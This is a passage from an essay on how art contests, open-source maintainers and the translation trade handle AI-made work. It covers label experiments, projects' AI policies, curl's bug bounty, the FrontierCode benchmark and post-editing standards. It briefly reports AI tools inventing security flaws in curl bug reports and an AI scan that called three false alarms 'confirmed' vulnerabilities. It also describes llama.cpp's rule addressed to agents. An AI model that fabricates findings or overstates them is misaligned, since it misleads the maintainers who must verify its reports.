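Artists who want to keep AI pictures out of shows and prizes have had to rely on the organisers. Allen's win at the state fair "outraged artists around the world", according to 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist*, and some organisers have since become much stricter.

Until January 2026, the art show at San Diego Comic-Con, a large comics convention, accepted AI pictures if exhibitors labelled them and didn't sell them. Exhibitors who had asked the software to copy somebody's style had to say so. After artists protested that month, the organisers banned any art made wholly or partly by AI.

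In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards, which have a similar ban, gave two prizes, including game of the year, to *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, then took both back within days. The studio had said when it entered that it hadn't used generative AI, but then confirmed that it had used some during development. It said that a few AI-made placeholder textures had stayed in the game by mistake and that it had replaced them soon after release. The game kept the game of the year prize it had won a week earlier at The Game Awards, a bigger ceremony with no such ban.

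The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, was more permissive. In April 2025 it said that AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances" of a nomination, and asked members to consider how far a person was at the heart of the creative work. Like the Copyright Office, it considers who made the creative choices, while Comic-Con and the Indie Game Awards consider whether anyone used AI at all. Their rule is simpler to state, but as with novels, the organisers mostly depend on entrants to disclose AI use.

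### The same picture with a different label

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people on how an AI label affects a picture's value. In the first, 119 people rated 28 pictures. The researchers randomly labelled half of them as human-made and half as AI-made for each person, so differences between the pictures couldn't explain the result. On a standardised scale, the AI label lowered ratings of how expensive a picture seemed by 0.57, how skilful it seemed by 0.48 and how much people liked it by 0.25. More than 70 percent of people said they couldn't have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

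In the second experiment, 415 people each saw the pictures with no labels, with every picture labelled as AI-made, or with a warning that some were AI-made but not which. Without both human-made and AI-made labels to compare, people no longer rated AI-labelled pictures as significantly less colourful or complex, but still thought them less skilful and less expensive. Most still accepted nearly all of them as art.

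Horton and colleagues call this a bias, but part of it may be a reasonable inference. A viewer who learns that software made a picture also learns something about how much skill its maker needed. Her opinion of the picture's colours, about which she has learned nothing new, barely changes.

The group that received only the warning also rated the pictures as less skilful than the group that saw no labels. If that holds outside the laboratory, human artists lose something when viewers suspect that any picture might be AI-made. Clear labels could help them. In the third experiment, with 405 people, a painting labelled as human-made got higher ratings when it followed one labelled as AI-made than when it followed another labelled as human-made. A follow-up with 789 people found the same effect on creativity ratings. But the participants were ordinary Americans estimating prices, not spending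 their own money.

### Can people tell without a label?

Viewers usually have to guess whether a picture was made by AI. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people, who judged 61 percent of the pictures correctly on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The blogger had left out AI pictures with obvious faults such as malformed hands, so the pictures in the test were harder to judge than those people saw online at the time.

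People who dislike AI art can't rely on their taste to avoid it. When respondents named their favourite picture, 47 percent of those with the lowest opinion of AI art chose an AI-generated one, and 80 percent of this group believed a person had made it. Respondents overall were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and this held for both AI-generated and human-made pictures. Because they named their favourite after judging all the pictures, the test can't show whether liking a picture made them think it was human-made or thinking it was human-made made them like it.

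Studies differ a great deal on how well people can tell real photographs from AI-generated images. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people trying to tell real photographs from Midjourney images were right 54 percent of the time. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes another experiment, which used real portraits and ones from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. People were right about 85 percent of the time in that experiment, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). Pavão deliberately picked difficult images, which probably explains much of the gap. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on who chose the pictures, and people trying to deceive a jury will choose carefully.

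### Craft, consent and commissions

Artists object to AI pictures for three reasons, which people often confuse. They say that the user has exercised no craft, that companies trained their software on artists' work without permission, and that AI takes away paid work. If a company trained a generator only on pictures whose makers had agreed and been paid, the objection about permission would no longer apply, but the other two still could.

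Licensing the training pictures would leave the craft objection unchanged, because it doesn't make the user any better at drawing. This objection, which was Baudelaire's, is strongest against someone who types a sentence and submits the result, and weaker against a painter who generates a background and repaints most of it. Every field faces the question of whether lack of effort is a good reason to reject work, but viewers do seem to care about the effort behind a picture. *Humans versus AI* describes an earlier study in which people became less prejudiced against machine-made art after watching videos of robots physically making it.

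The consent objection would mostly disappear if AI companies got artists' permission and paid them. Futurism's *Slop Protection* reports critics' complaint that AI companies exploited artists "who have yet to be fairly remunerated". This objection also explains why some bans cover even trivial uses. A placeholder texture would hardly matter if lack of craft were the only problem, but if the software depends on work that companies took without asking, every use benefits from the taking, however skilled the user.

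A fair licence for AI training would let artists refuse and still sell their pictures. Adobe trained its Firefly generator largely on its own stock library, and some contributors complained that they had never expected the contracts they signed to cover this.

American courts haven't settled whether companies can legally train image generators on pictures without permission. Artists brought the first class action against image-generation companies in January 2023, and the defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In September 2026 the judge moved the main hearing to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Newer cases are at an earlier stage, including one in which a car-photography company alleges that Stability AI and Runway trained on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according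 to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

The objection about lost commissions would remain if AI generators were licensed, and it might get stronger, because publishers that now avoid AI covers for fear of lawsuits could use them without worrying. Copyright law offers illustrators little help here, because it protects particular pictures and not the job of making them. One freelance artist accused Hachette of using AI to make covers for the novelist Sandra Brown out of his artwork. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed the claims for now in July 2026 because the artist hadn't shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art. Even if he is right about how Hachette made them, a cover that doesn't resemble his work can still take the place of one he would have been hired to make. Copyright's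 human-authorship rule does give publishers one reason to keep hiring illustrators, since they can't stop rivals from reusing a purely AI-generated cover.

### What artists who use AI reply

Artists who use AI answer the craft objection by describing their work. Allen says he chose the scene and tone, revised his prompts hundreds of times, picked among the results and edited the one he chose. His lawyers also point out that the picture "literally won a state art competition" (IPWatchdog, *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work*, 2025). The prize shows that the judges liked the picture, but not how much of what they liked came from him. He has made that harder to establish by refusing to show the Copyright Office his prompts. He compared revealing them to explaining a magic trick, which seems "far less impressive" once people know how it works. The label experiments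 suggest he is right that audiences would be less impressed, but people usually admire a painter more after watching her paint.

On consent, defenders of AI art say that human artists also learn by studying pictures without asking permission. This is true, and learning from pictures isn't wrong in itself. But the comparison doesn't show that learning for profit on a generator's scale is harmless, because a student needs years to learn an illustrator's style and then becomes one more competitor, while a generator can offer an imitation to millions of people at once.

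Some artists avoid the consent problem by training software on their own pictures. When Christie's held an auction of AI art in early 2025, thousands of people signed a letter asking it to cancel, because companies had trained many of the models on copyrighted work without a licence. Christie's replied that in most cases the artists had trained the AI on their own material. That fully answers the consent objection for a model trained only on the artist's own work, but an artist who adapts a general image generator to her own style still depends on other people's pictures.

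## How do programmers decide whose code to accept?

Nobody needs a licence to write software, and few users care who wrote it. The main gate is peer review, which is easiest to see in open-source projects, where anyone can read and copy the code and propose changes. The people who look after a project, called maintainers, decide which changes to accept. Many of them are volunteers, although companies and governments depend on their work.

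### How a stranger's change gets in

Suppose a user notices that an open-source calendar program shows the wrong time for meetings abroad. She copies the code to her own account on GitHub, a website that hosts many such projects, and fixes the bug. She then sends the maintainers a pull request, which asks them to add her change to the official version and shows every line she added or removed. Automatic tests check that the program still does what it did before. A maintainer reads the change, asks questions and often asks for revisions. If he is satisfied, he merges it, and everyone who installs the next version gets it.

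Nobody asks contributors for their names or degrees. According to Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, this openness relied on maintainers assuming that a person had written each change and understood it, that this person could vouch for their right to contribute it, and that their effort would be worth the reviewer's time. These assumptions mostly held because a plausible change took much longer to write than to read. People who couldn't program rarely managed to write one, and programmers didn't want to spend a weekend on a change the maintainers would refuse.

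### When writing costs less than reading

Suppose a change takes a contributor six hours to write, and having it merged is worth nine hours of effort to her, for the fix and for her reputation. She will try only if her chance of acceptance is better than two in three. With an AI agent she needs ten minutes, so she will try at any chance better than one in 54. Submitting therefore now makes sense for many people whose chances used to be too low to justify the effort.

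The maintainer still needs an hour to review each change. Had he written the accepted ones himself, each would have taken him three hours.

| Per month | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 10 | 60 |
| Changes good enough to merge | 7 | 9 |
| Hours the maintainer spends reviewing | 10 | 60 |
| Hours he saves by not writing the merged changes | 21 | 27 |

The maintainer now loses 33 hours a month handling code from strangers, which used to save him 11, even though they send him two more good changes than before. A rejected change takes the contributor ten minutes and the maintainer an hour of unpaid work.

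With these numbers, reviewing strangers' work is worthwhile only if more than one change in three is good. That threshold rises to two in three if the maintainer can use AI to produce and check the same change himself in an hour and a half. Even a careful contributor then has less to offer him than she used to.

Programmers can save time by rejecting changes at a glance. Hora and colleagues found 188 measures against low-quality AI work in projects' rules, and 91 of them were to close such pull requests quickly, with little or no review. The developers of Flink, a data-processing system, look for signs such as tests that don't exercise the change. But programmers who judge this quickly will sometimes reject a good change that resembles a bad one.

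### What projects ask of contributors

Some of the first written rules were bans. On 14 April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, voted unanimously to forbid any contribution made with help from AI language tools. Górny (2024), in *AI policy approved*, writes that the council may reconsider if someone finds a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. According to heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, the ethical concerns included wasted energy and lost jobs. On quality, Górny accepted that language models can help people who know what they are doing, but he didn't trust every contributor to have that knowledge, since the models are good at producing "plausible-looking nonsense".

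NetBSD, another free operating system, published a slightly looser rule a month later, in *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024). Its developers presume that AI-generated code is "tainted", meaning that they can't be sure they have the right to distribute it. Nobody may add such code without written approval from the project's core group. This resembles the illustrators' objection about consent, but NetBSD's developers are worried about their own legal position, and better code wouldn't remove that worry.

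Most projects that have written rules on AI allow it. Hora and colleagues searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found AI rules in 245 of them, about one in eight. Adding 36 well-known projects and organisations gave them 281 policies, of which 83.3 percent permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9 percent forbid it. The developers of the programming language Zig, for example, refuse all AI-generated code and prose. Of the 92 separate AI policy files that the researchers followed over time, 84 date from 2026.

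Projects that allow AI-assisted code usually set conditions. Nearly half of the policies require contributors to disclose their use of AI, which lets reviewers know when to look harder, but projects disagree about what to disclose. Contributors to RustPython must name the tool and the extent of its help. Contributors to Requests, a popular Python library, must delete any tag that credits an AI as co-author and take responsibility for every line. The Linux kernel's developers stopped asking for the model's name because they didn't want to give AI companies free advertising. Maintainers of the game engine Godot presume that a change of under 15 lines is trivial.

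The maintainers of Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, promise not to penalize contributors for using AI, but they reject a pull request if they suspect undisclosed use. Honest people do better under this rule than under the Nebula Awards' rule, which disqualifies anyone who admits to using a language model. But Deno's maintainers can still reject an honest person's code because it looks like AI wrote it.

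Two thirds of the policies go further and require a person to review, test or understand the work. PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use products, tells contributors to "be ready to explain" their code. An explanation is harder to fake than a declaration, and in the data science experiment, novices did badly on questions about the reports they had submitted.

A contributor can also paste the maintainer's question into a chatbot and send back the answer. This may be why 27.8 percent of the policies ban AI from comments and discussions, twice the share that allow it there. Many of the projects with this ban accept AI-generated code. The ban is harder on people who struggle to write in English, and some projects, such as the database tool Directus, let contributors use AI to translate their writing.

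### The end of curl's bug bounty

curl is a small program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions all over the world. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws in it, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Over the years it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. More than 15 percent of reports used to turn out to be real, but in 2025 fewer than 5 percent did. Many of the others described flaws that an AI had made up, and curl's security team had to investigate them because a real one could affect billions of devices.

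LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, lists several defences tried by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. He added a question about AI use to the reporting form, but reporters answered honestly only the first three or four times. Banning them failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

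In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reported that by April the false reports had gone, confirmed flaws were back to 15 or 16 percent of reports, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Almost all the reports involved AI. When someone asked on social media what curl had done to improve them, he replied, under the username bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

Better AI tools seem a more likely main cause than curl's decision to stop paying for reports. That decision may have put off people who were hoping to get lucky, but it can't explain why maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and many other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend. If better tools were the main cause, a ban adopted in 2025 to keep out nonsense would have kept out reports of real security flaws a few months later.

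Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' work. Someone still has to verify each flaw, write a fix, work out which versions it affects and publish a warning. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest, and Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The team kept supporting paying customers during the break, but no worried companies signed up as a result. In October he announced that the next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including only the third since 2021 that the team had rated as high severity.

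### Judging the code or judging the person

A security report is easier to check than most contributions because the reporter can attach a small program that triggers the flaw. The maintainer can run it to confirm the flaw, no matter who wrote it or how. Some projects now want similar evidence for ordinary changes. The revisions that Hora and colleagues tracked include one that requires proof that AI-assisted pull requests work, and another whose author described it as a way to "gate contributions on evidence, not permission".

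Under these rules, maintainers judge the code. This works well for a fix, because they can check whether the fault is gone, but a demonstration can't show that a new feature is worth having or that the next developer will be able to follow the code. Someone has to read the code to judge that, so maintainers who are short of time look for reasons to trust or distrust the author instead.

Requiring contributors to explain their code tests their understanding, but other rules depend on whether the maintainers already know the contributor. The developers of Mypy, which checks Python programs for errors, close mostly AI-generated pull requests from new contributors. Docusaurus, Facebook's tool for building websites, requires contributors to agree on significant changes with the team beforehand. The database project PocketBase temporarily accepted pull requests only from existing collaborators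 and invited others to post links to their own copies of the project. Ghostty, a terminal program, blocks people who submit obvious AI junk and adds them to a public list that other projects may consult.

Mypy's maintainers are using a contributor's record to make a fairly good guess with little effort, instead of doing a laborious check. If someone's last ten changes caused no trouble, the eleventh probably deserves less suspicion than a stranger's first. A rule that binds newcomers and exempts established members usually suggests that insiders are protecting themselves, but there is less reason to think so here, because volunteers who turn strangers away lose free help and gain no customers.

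These measures hurt beginners, who can't build a record in a project that won't read their work. Freelancers without reputation scores had the same problem when employers stopped trusting proposals. A shared list like Ghostty's also spreads one maintainer's mistake to other projects. Hora and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether such measures discourage legitimate contributors or whether projects can sustain them.

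At least one project has a rule that favours newcomers. It bans AI only on tasks that its maintainers have labelled as easy and supplied with instructions, presumably because beginners learn from those tasks and AI agents would otherwise complete them all.

Many projects that accept AI-assisted code refuse contributions from unsupervised agents, and a few rules address the agents directly. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, have written instructions telling any such agent that comes across the project to stop and to update its memory so that it excludes llama.cpp from its targets. This works only if the agent follows the project's rules when the person who launched it did not.

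### Would a maintainer merge it?

If AI wrote code as good as a trusted contributor's, maintainers would have less need to ask who sent it. Most coding tests can't show whether it does, because they check only whether a program works. Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent called Devin, has built a test of whether a maintainer would accept the code. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain and defined what would make a change acceptable there. They spent over 40 hours on each task.

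Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, released in October. The instructions are informal, as a colleague's might be, and the AI has to work out the rest from the existing code. If the instructions mention a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the program, a good solution fixes it in both places. The graders also check whether the AI reused existing code, followed the project's conventions and wrote tests that would catch a real mistake. Some requirements are blocking, so a change that fails any of them scores zero.

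Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at the launch, with 45.5 percent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent. In November, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, and the share of its changes that met every blocking requirement must be at least that high, because a change that meets them all can still lose points on the other requirements. For example, a model that met them on 60 percent of tasks and earned 82 percent of the points on those tasks would score about 49. So Fable 5.2 probably stayed within the maintainers' hard limits more than half the time, on changes larger than most strangers would attempt.

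Cognition published no score for human contributors, which would be the natural comparison. The standard also seems stricter than the one real maintainers apply. In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because reviewers kept finding rare cases that the accepted change had missed. In one task, an AI agent checking the material found a security hole in code the project was already using.

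Even so, the best model fails too often for anyone to merge a stranger's AI-generated change without reading it. A volunteer also can't use FrontierCode's method to check the changes he receives, because each task took more than a working week to prepare.

### Building software without reading it

Outside open source, programmers often have no reviewer, only a client who wants something that works. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied activity on a large freelance platform between September 2021 and August 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, clients posted fewer jobs in the kinds of work it could help with. The number of freelancers competing for those jobs fell by less, especially in programming, because freelancers moved into it from other work. Programming jobs paid about $345 on average, compared with $239 for other jobs.

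ChatGPT lowered the barrier to programming, but mostly for people who were already succeeding at something else. The freelancers who moved into programming tended to have better ratings and higher earnings per bid, and they earned more afterward. Liu and colleagues measured skill by success on the platform, which probably includes knowing how to deal with clients. AI tools in 2023 also produced pieces of code that somebody still had to fit together. An agent can now build the whole program, so a beginner today needs much less skill.

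In early 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by describing what you want and accepting the code without reading it. Some open-source projects welcome it. Gemini Voyager's maintainers tell contributors that they needn't fully understand every line an agent wrote. Plate's maintainers, who develop a text-editing toolkit, invite vibe-coded pull requests and ask for the prompts where possible. Only three of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues studied allow so little human involvement.

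The argument for vibe coding is strongest when people build things for themselves. A teacher who needs a program to arrange her seating plan would never have hired a programmer. She can see whether the plan is right, and she loses only an afternoon if the program breaks, so telling her that this isn't real programming doesn't protect anyone.

The argument gets weaker once the program holds other people's information. Suppose the volunteer at the tenants' advice office builds an online form that collects tenants' names, addresses and complaints. It works when she tests it, but each case has a number in its web address, and anyone who changes the number can read the next tenant's file. Neither she nor the tenants can see the fault by using the form as intended. An experienced developer would look for it first, and so would an attacker, with the same AI tools that curl's reporters use.

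Asking an AI to check the code would probably help her. AI reviewers often notice problems in proposed changes to curl after human reviewers have finished. But somebody has to judge the AI's findings. When Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl in May 2026, it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the curl team found that one was a real but minor vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. The volunteer, unable to tell them apart, would have had to accept all five or ignore them all.

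Code also has to be maintained. Curl is nearly thirty years old, and its developers have rewritten the average line about four times. Over that long, writing the first version takes little work compared with changing it safely. When the volunteer leaves, her colleagues will inherit the form, and none of them will know how it controls who may open a file. Vibe coders reply that an agent can make the changes too, and each new generation of models makes that more plausible. FrontierCode tests more or less this job, fitting a change into a large existing program, and the best score so far is below half.

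## How did translation turn into checking machine output?

Translators were correcting machine output years before programmers were. Once software could produce a usable draft, the agencies that pass work from clients to freelancers began paying translators to fix machine drafts, a task known as post-editing. Anyone may sell translations in most countries, so the profession has relied mainly on voluntary standards of competence to distinguish qualified translators from unqualified ones. Pay has fallen anyway, and agencies now deliver some translations that nobody has checked.

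### From translating to post-editing

Suppose a client wants a German maintenance manual in English. The agency runs it through translation software, which splits the text into segments, usually sentences, and drafts the English. The agency then sends a freelancer the German and the draft side by side. She compares them segment by segment and keeps the English, repairs it or writes a new version. A project manager then confirms that the result matches what the client ordered.

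ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017), the International Organization for Standardization's standard on post-editing, distinguishes two levels of this work. Light post-editing aims only for a text that people can understand, while full post-editing aims for one comparable to a human translation. If the draft reads "The pump is since Monday out of service", a light post-editor leaves it alone because nobody will misunderstand it, while a full post-editor changes it to "has been out of service since Monday". If the draft reads "in service" instead of "out of service", both have to correct it.

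In full post-editing, a translator works with the original, the machine draft and the final version. The *Financial Times* newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* quotes Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan. He finds a thorough check "two or three times harder than pure translation work" because he has to question both the original and the draft at once. That is one translator's estimate, and correcting a good draft of a parts list is probably quicker than translating it from scratch.

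### A wrong dose in perfect Spanish

Suppose a doctor writes "Take one tablet every other day" for a patient who reads only Spanish, and translation software produces *Tome un comprimido dos veces al día*. The Spanish is faultless and describes an ordinary dose, but it means "twice a day", so the patient would take four tablets every two days instead of one. The correct phrase, *cada dos días* ("every two days"), also contains the Spanish words for "two" and "day".

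The doctor can't read Spanish and the patient can't read English, so neither can catch the mistranslated sentence in the leaflet. A Spanish editor who polished the leaflet without seeing the original would miss it too. ISO's *Translation services* (2015), the standard known as ISO 17100, calls a check of the translation alone "review" and a comparison with the original "revision".

Current software probably gets a sentence this simple right nearly every time. The doctor could also use a second program to translate the Spanish back into English, and "twice a day" would alert her. Back-translation helps less with longer, vaguer sentences. If the wording comes back slightly different, she can't tell which program changed it, and the second program may hide the first one's mistake.

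People usually buy translations because they can't read one of the languages, so they struggle to judge the quality. If a post-editor returns a draft unchanged, the client doesn't know whether the software got everything right or the post-editor skimmed it. Nor can he see what a careful translator's extra hour adds, so he has little reason to pay for it until something goes wrong. Hidden faults like these make the best case for gatekeeping. But translators can also take advantage of the client's ignorance by charging him for checks he doesn't need, such as on a hotel menu that was already fine.

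### Less pay for each word

Agencies usually pay for post-editing by the word or by the minute of video, at a lower rate than for translating from scratch. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, told the FT that one big agency cut its rate from $5 a minute to $1.50 when it moved to post-editing. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

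At Čermoch's rates, a 45-minute episode used to pay $225 and now pays $67.50. A translator who needed nine hours for it earned $25 an hour. To earn the same by post-editing, she has to finish in 2.7 hours. If she checks every line properly and takes six, she earns $11.25 an hour. Since nobody else knows how closely she read, she can raise her hourly pay by reading less closely.

Agencies can also pay by the hour or by edit distance, which measures how much of the draft the post-editor changed. Under edit distance, a post-editor who reads a page closely and correctly leaves it alone earns almost nothing for that page. *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) describes a study in which eight British language companies considered these two methods the least useful, but admitted that per-word rates had pitfalls for freelancers.

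Many experienced translators told the FT that they refuse post-editing work, and that less skilled people are taking it instead. If so, the hardest reading goes to people less able to do it, and the pay discourages them from taking their time.

*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) treats translation as the precedent for what is now happening to freelancers generally. Clients use AI for the routine part of a job and then hire a freelancer to correct the output, for less than they once paid for original work. Rajpal argues that this deskills freelancers in two ways. They lose practice because time they once spent writing or translating now goes into removing errors. And since clients regard correction as something almost anyone can do, they no longer pay expert rates for it. Unlike salaried staff, freelancers have no employer to retrain them.

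Rajpal calls the present arrangement a trap, because better software will remove the need for correction too, and people who spent years correcting will have neither kept their old skill nor learned a new one. Rajpal's position paper draws on interviews with freelancers that are not yet published, and it gives no figures for how much skill translators have lost. The prediction that correction work will disappear has better support, since the FT has heard that more companies are dropping post-editing because they are satisfied with plain machine translation.

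### Two standards

ISO 17100 is the closest thing commercial translation has to a professional entry requirement. It requires translators to be competent in translation, both languages, research, both cultures, the technology and the subject. An agency that follows it must keep documented proof that each translator has a degree in translation, a degree in another field plus two years of full-time translating, or five years of full-time translating. A second person who meets the same requirements and has worked in the subject must then revise the translation against the original.

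Agencies can choose whether to meet these conditions, so the standard works like a certificate in other occupations rather than a licence. A client who wants the protection has to know that the standard exists and ask for it.

The drafters of ISO 17100 excluded machine translation followed by post-editing, so an agency can't use the standard to vouch for it. Under the standard, a translator who accepts a machine suggestion for a sentence in her editing program isn't post-editing, but she is if the agency sends her the whole text as a machine draft. A translator who accepted every suggestion would end up with the same text as a post-editor who changed nothing, but only the translator's work could be delivered under ISO 17100.

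ISO 18587 followed in 2017 with separate rules for post-editing. It covers post-editors' skills and qualifications and the process they should follow. Its requirements apply only to full post-editing, and an annex describes light post-editing for information only. The introduction justifies keeping a human involved by stating that no system's output can be "qualified as equal to the output of human translation". The committee wrote this before language models, and clients who now accept unedited output evidently think it is good enough for some purposes, whether or not it equals human translation.

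Neither standard has a new edition that addresses language models yet. The revision of ISO 18587 is further along. Crossley, writing for the ATC, a British association of translation companies, said in *ISO 18587* that the new edition should appear in October 2026. But DIN (2026), the German standards body, was still collecting public comments on the draft until 11 November. Crossley also reported that the group wanted to replace "machine translation" in the title with "non-human translation", to include generative AI, but that ISO's rules didn't allow it. DIN's title for the draft does say "non-human translation output", so the group seems to have got the change it wanted.

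According to Crossley, the draft puts more weight on what the customer asks for and helps project managers decide whether a text suits post-editing. The second change reduces risk because a manager can send a hotel menu to the software and keep a medicine leaflet for a translator. Following the customer's wishes is a less certain safeguard when the customer can't read the translation.

The current edition of ISO 17100, the standard for translation services, dates from 2015, and ISO lists its replacement as an early draft by a working group. Balbo's *Planned Revision of ISO 17100* describes one dispute among the revisers, over whether post-editing is a first translation, which a second person must then revise, or is itself the revision. A machine-drafted leaflet would need two people under the first view but only one under the second, which puts the software in the translator's place. Some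 people in the industry want to merge ISO 17100 with the standard for post-editing because post-editors and translators who use software suggestions now do such similar work.

Critics also call the required qualifications Eurocentric. A language with few speakers online may have no university course in translation and too little paid work for anyone to translate full time for five years. The best translator available could therefore meet none of the standard's requirements. Whatever its drafters intended, the rule works against her much as a closed guild would, without giving the client a better translator.

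### What happened to jobs

Post-editing and free translation software both changed translators' work before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, two Oxford economists, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate came out as an app. Employment of translators did worse where people used Google Translate more. Those areas may also differ in other ways, but the result held when the economists used an instrumental variable, a technique for isolating differences in use that are unrelated to the local market for translators, and when they ran placebo tests, which look for the effect where there shouldn't be one.

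Frey estimates the loss at about 28,000 translator jobs that would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023, or about 40 in each local market. The economists also found that improvements in machine translation reduced demand for workers who speak Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German, so the effect extended beyond translators.

The decline has since steepened. Translators' share of American employment is almost 20 percent below its peak, according to the FT, and their typical pay is consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time. Those figures cover only employees. On the main online marketplaces for freelancers, new translation projects fell by nearly half in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

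That fall alone doesn't show how large ChatGPT's effect was. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared translators on one platform with similar freelancers in construction design, a field that ChatGPT affected less, and found that translators took on 9 percent fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release. This estimate is much smaller than the overall fall, partly because it covers only the first months and only people already on the platform. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research finding that, before ChatGPT, the spread of Google Translate to more language pairs had already cut online orders for routine translations by 13 to 20 percent.

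Girletti and Lefer cite the 2025 European Language Industry Survey, which 654 freelancers in 42 countries answered. Fewer than half thought freelance translation was a viable long-term career, and 23 percent were considering leaving it. Among those with under two years' experience, the share who thought it viable fell from 69 percent in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025. The results reveal little about any one country, and 40 percent of the respondents came from France, Italy and Hungary. The survey also covers only people who chose to answer, and it leaves out everyone who had already quit.

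Results were more positive in a different 2024 survey, where about 70 percent of the 600 respondents said their rates had held steady or risen and only 35.5 percent reported less work. Girletti and Lefer's own survey of freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland found falling rates and less work because of AI, but most respondents still liked the job itself. A steady rate can also hide a loss, because a translator may charge the same per word for translation while agencies send her mostly post-editing.

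In China, nearly 30 percent of translation tasks now go out with no human involvement, and about 40 percent combine machine translation with post-editing, according to an industry study for 2026 reported in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026). Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, said no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation. If both are true, the translations done without humans must be mostly of the sort that never reached publishers.

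虎嗅网's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026) ("The Narrow Road for Young Translators") interviewed four Chinese translators about pay. One of them, Anna, founded a translation company in 2017, when high-end written work earned 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters. The usual rate is now 150 to 200 yuan or less. This comparison overstates the drop a little, because it sets high-end work then against ordinary work now. The pandemic and the departure of foreign firms also hurt the trade. Anna moved into medical work, where a full day of top-level interpreting for a direct client can bring 8,000 yuan, compared with 3,500 for a day in 2017.

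Beginners can't follow her path. They used to learn on cheap, easy jobs, which clients now give to software or price at 30 or 40 yuan per thousand characters. For better work, clients want someone with years of experience. Beginners' problem looks like that of junior staff at firms that adopt AI, except that freelancers have no senior colleagues who might give them harder work.

Software developers have often had the opposite experience. The FT's explanation, which fits the expertise model, is that AI took over typing code, the routine part of programming. In translation, it took over the expert part, finding how to say something in another language, and left translators to check the output.

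### Where the law asks for a person

By law, some translations still require an authorised translator. In much of continental Europe, courts and public offices often accept a foreign judgment or birth certificate only with a sworn translation, made by someone a court or ministry has authorised. Sworn translators may draft with software, but they sign the result and are responsible for it. The United States has no equivalent role, and its immigration authorities accept a translation from anyone who certifies that they are competent to translate and that the translation is complete and accurate. Like the Authors Guild's certificate for human-written books, this certification depends on the signer's honesty.

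Courts need people who can interpret for a witness on the spot. Under the Court Interpreters Act of 1978, American federal judges must use a certified interpreter in cases the government brings when a party or witness mainly speaks another language, or an otherwise qualified one if nobody certified is reasonably available. The protective reason for requiring qualifications is unusually strong here, because a defendant who can't follow the trial can't object to a mistranslation. European Union law gives suspects a right to interpretation and to translations of essential documents that are good enough for fair proceedings. Under that law, countries should also try to keep registers of qualified interpreters and translators.

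The American health-care rule comes closest to making post-editing a legal duty. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services required hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. The tablet instruction meets at least the second condition. A qualified translator must read and write both languages well and know the specialised vocabulary, but does not need a degree. A bilingual nurse might therefore qualify, although she would probably not meet the requirements of ISO 17100.

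In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an order from 2000 that had told federal agencies to improve services for people with limited English. His order did not repeal the health-care rule, but that rule depends heavily on officials who want to enforce it, because patients who can't read English are unlikely to notice when a hospital ignores it.

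### People who never had a translator

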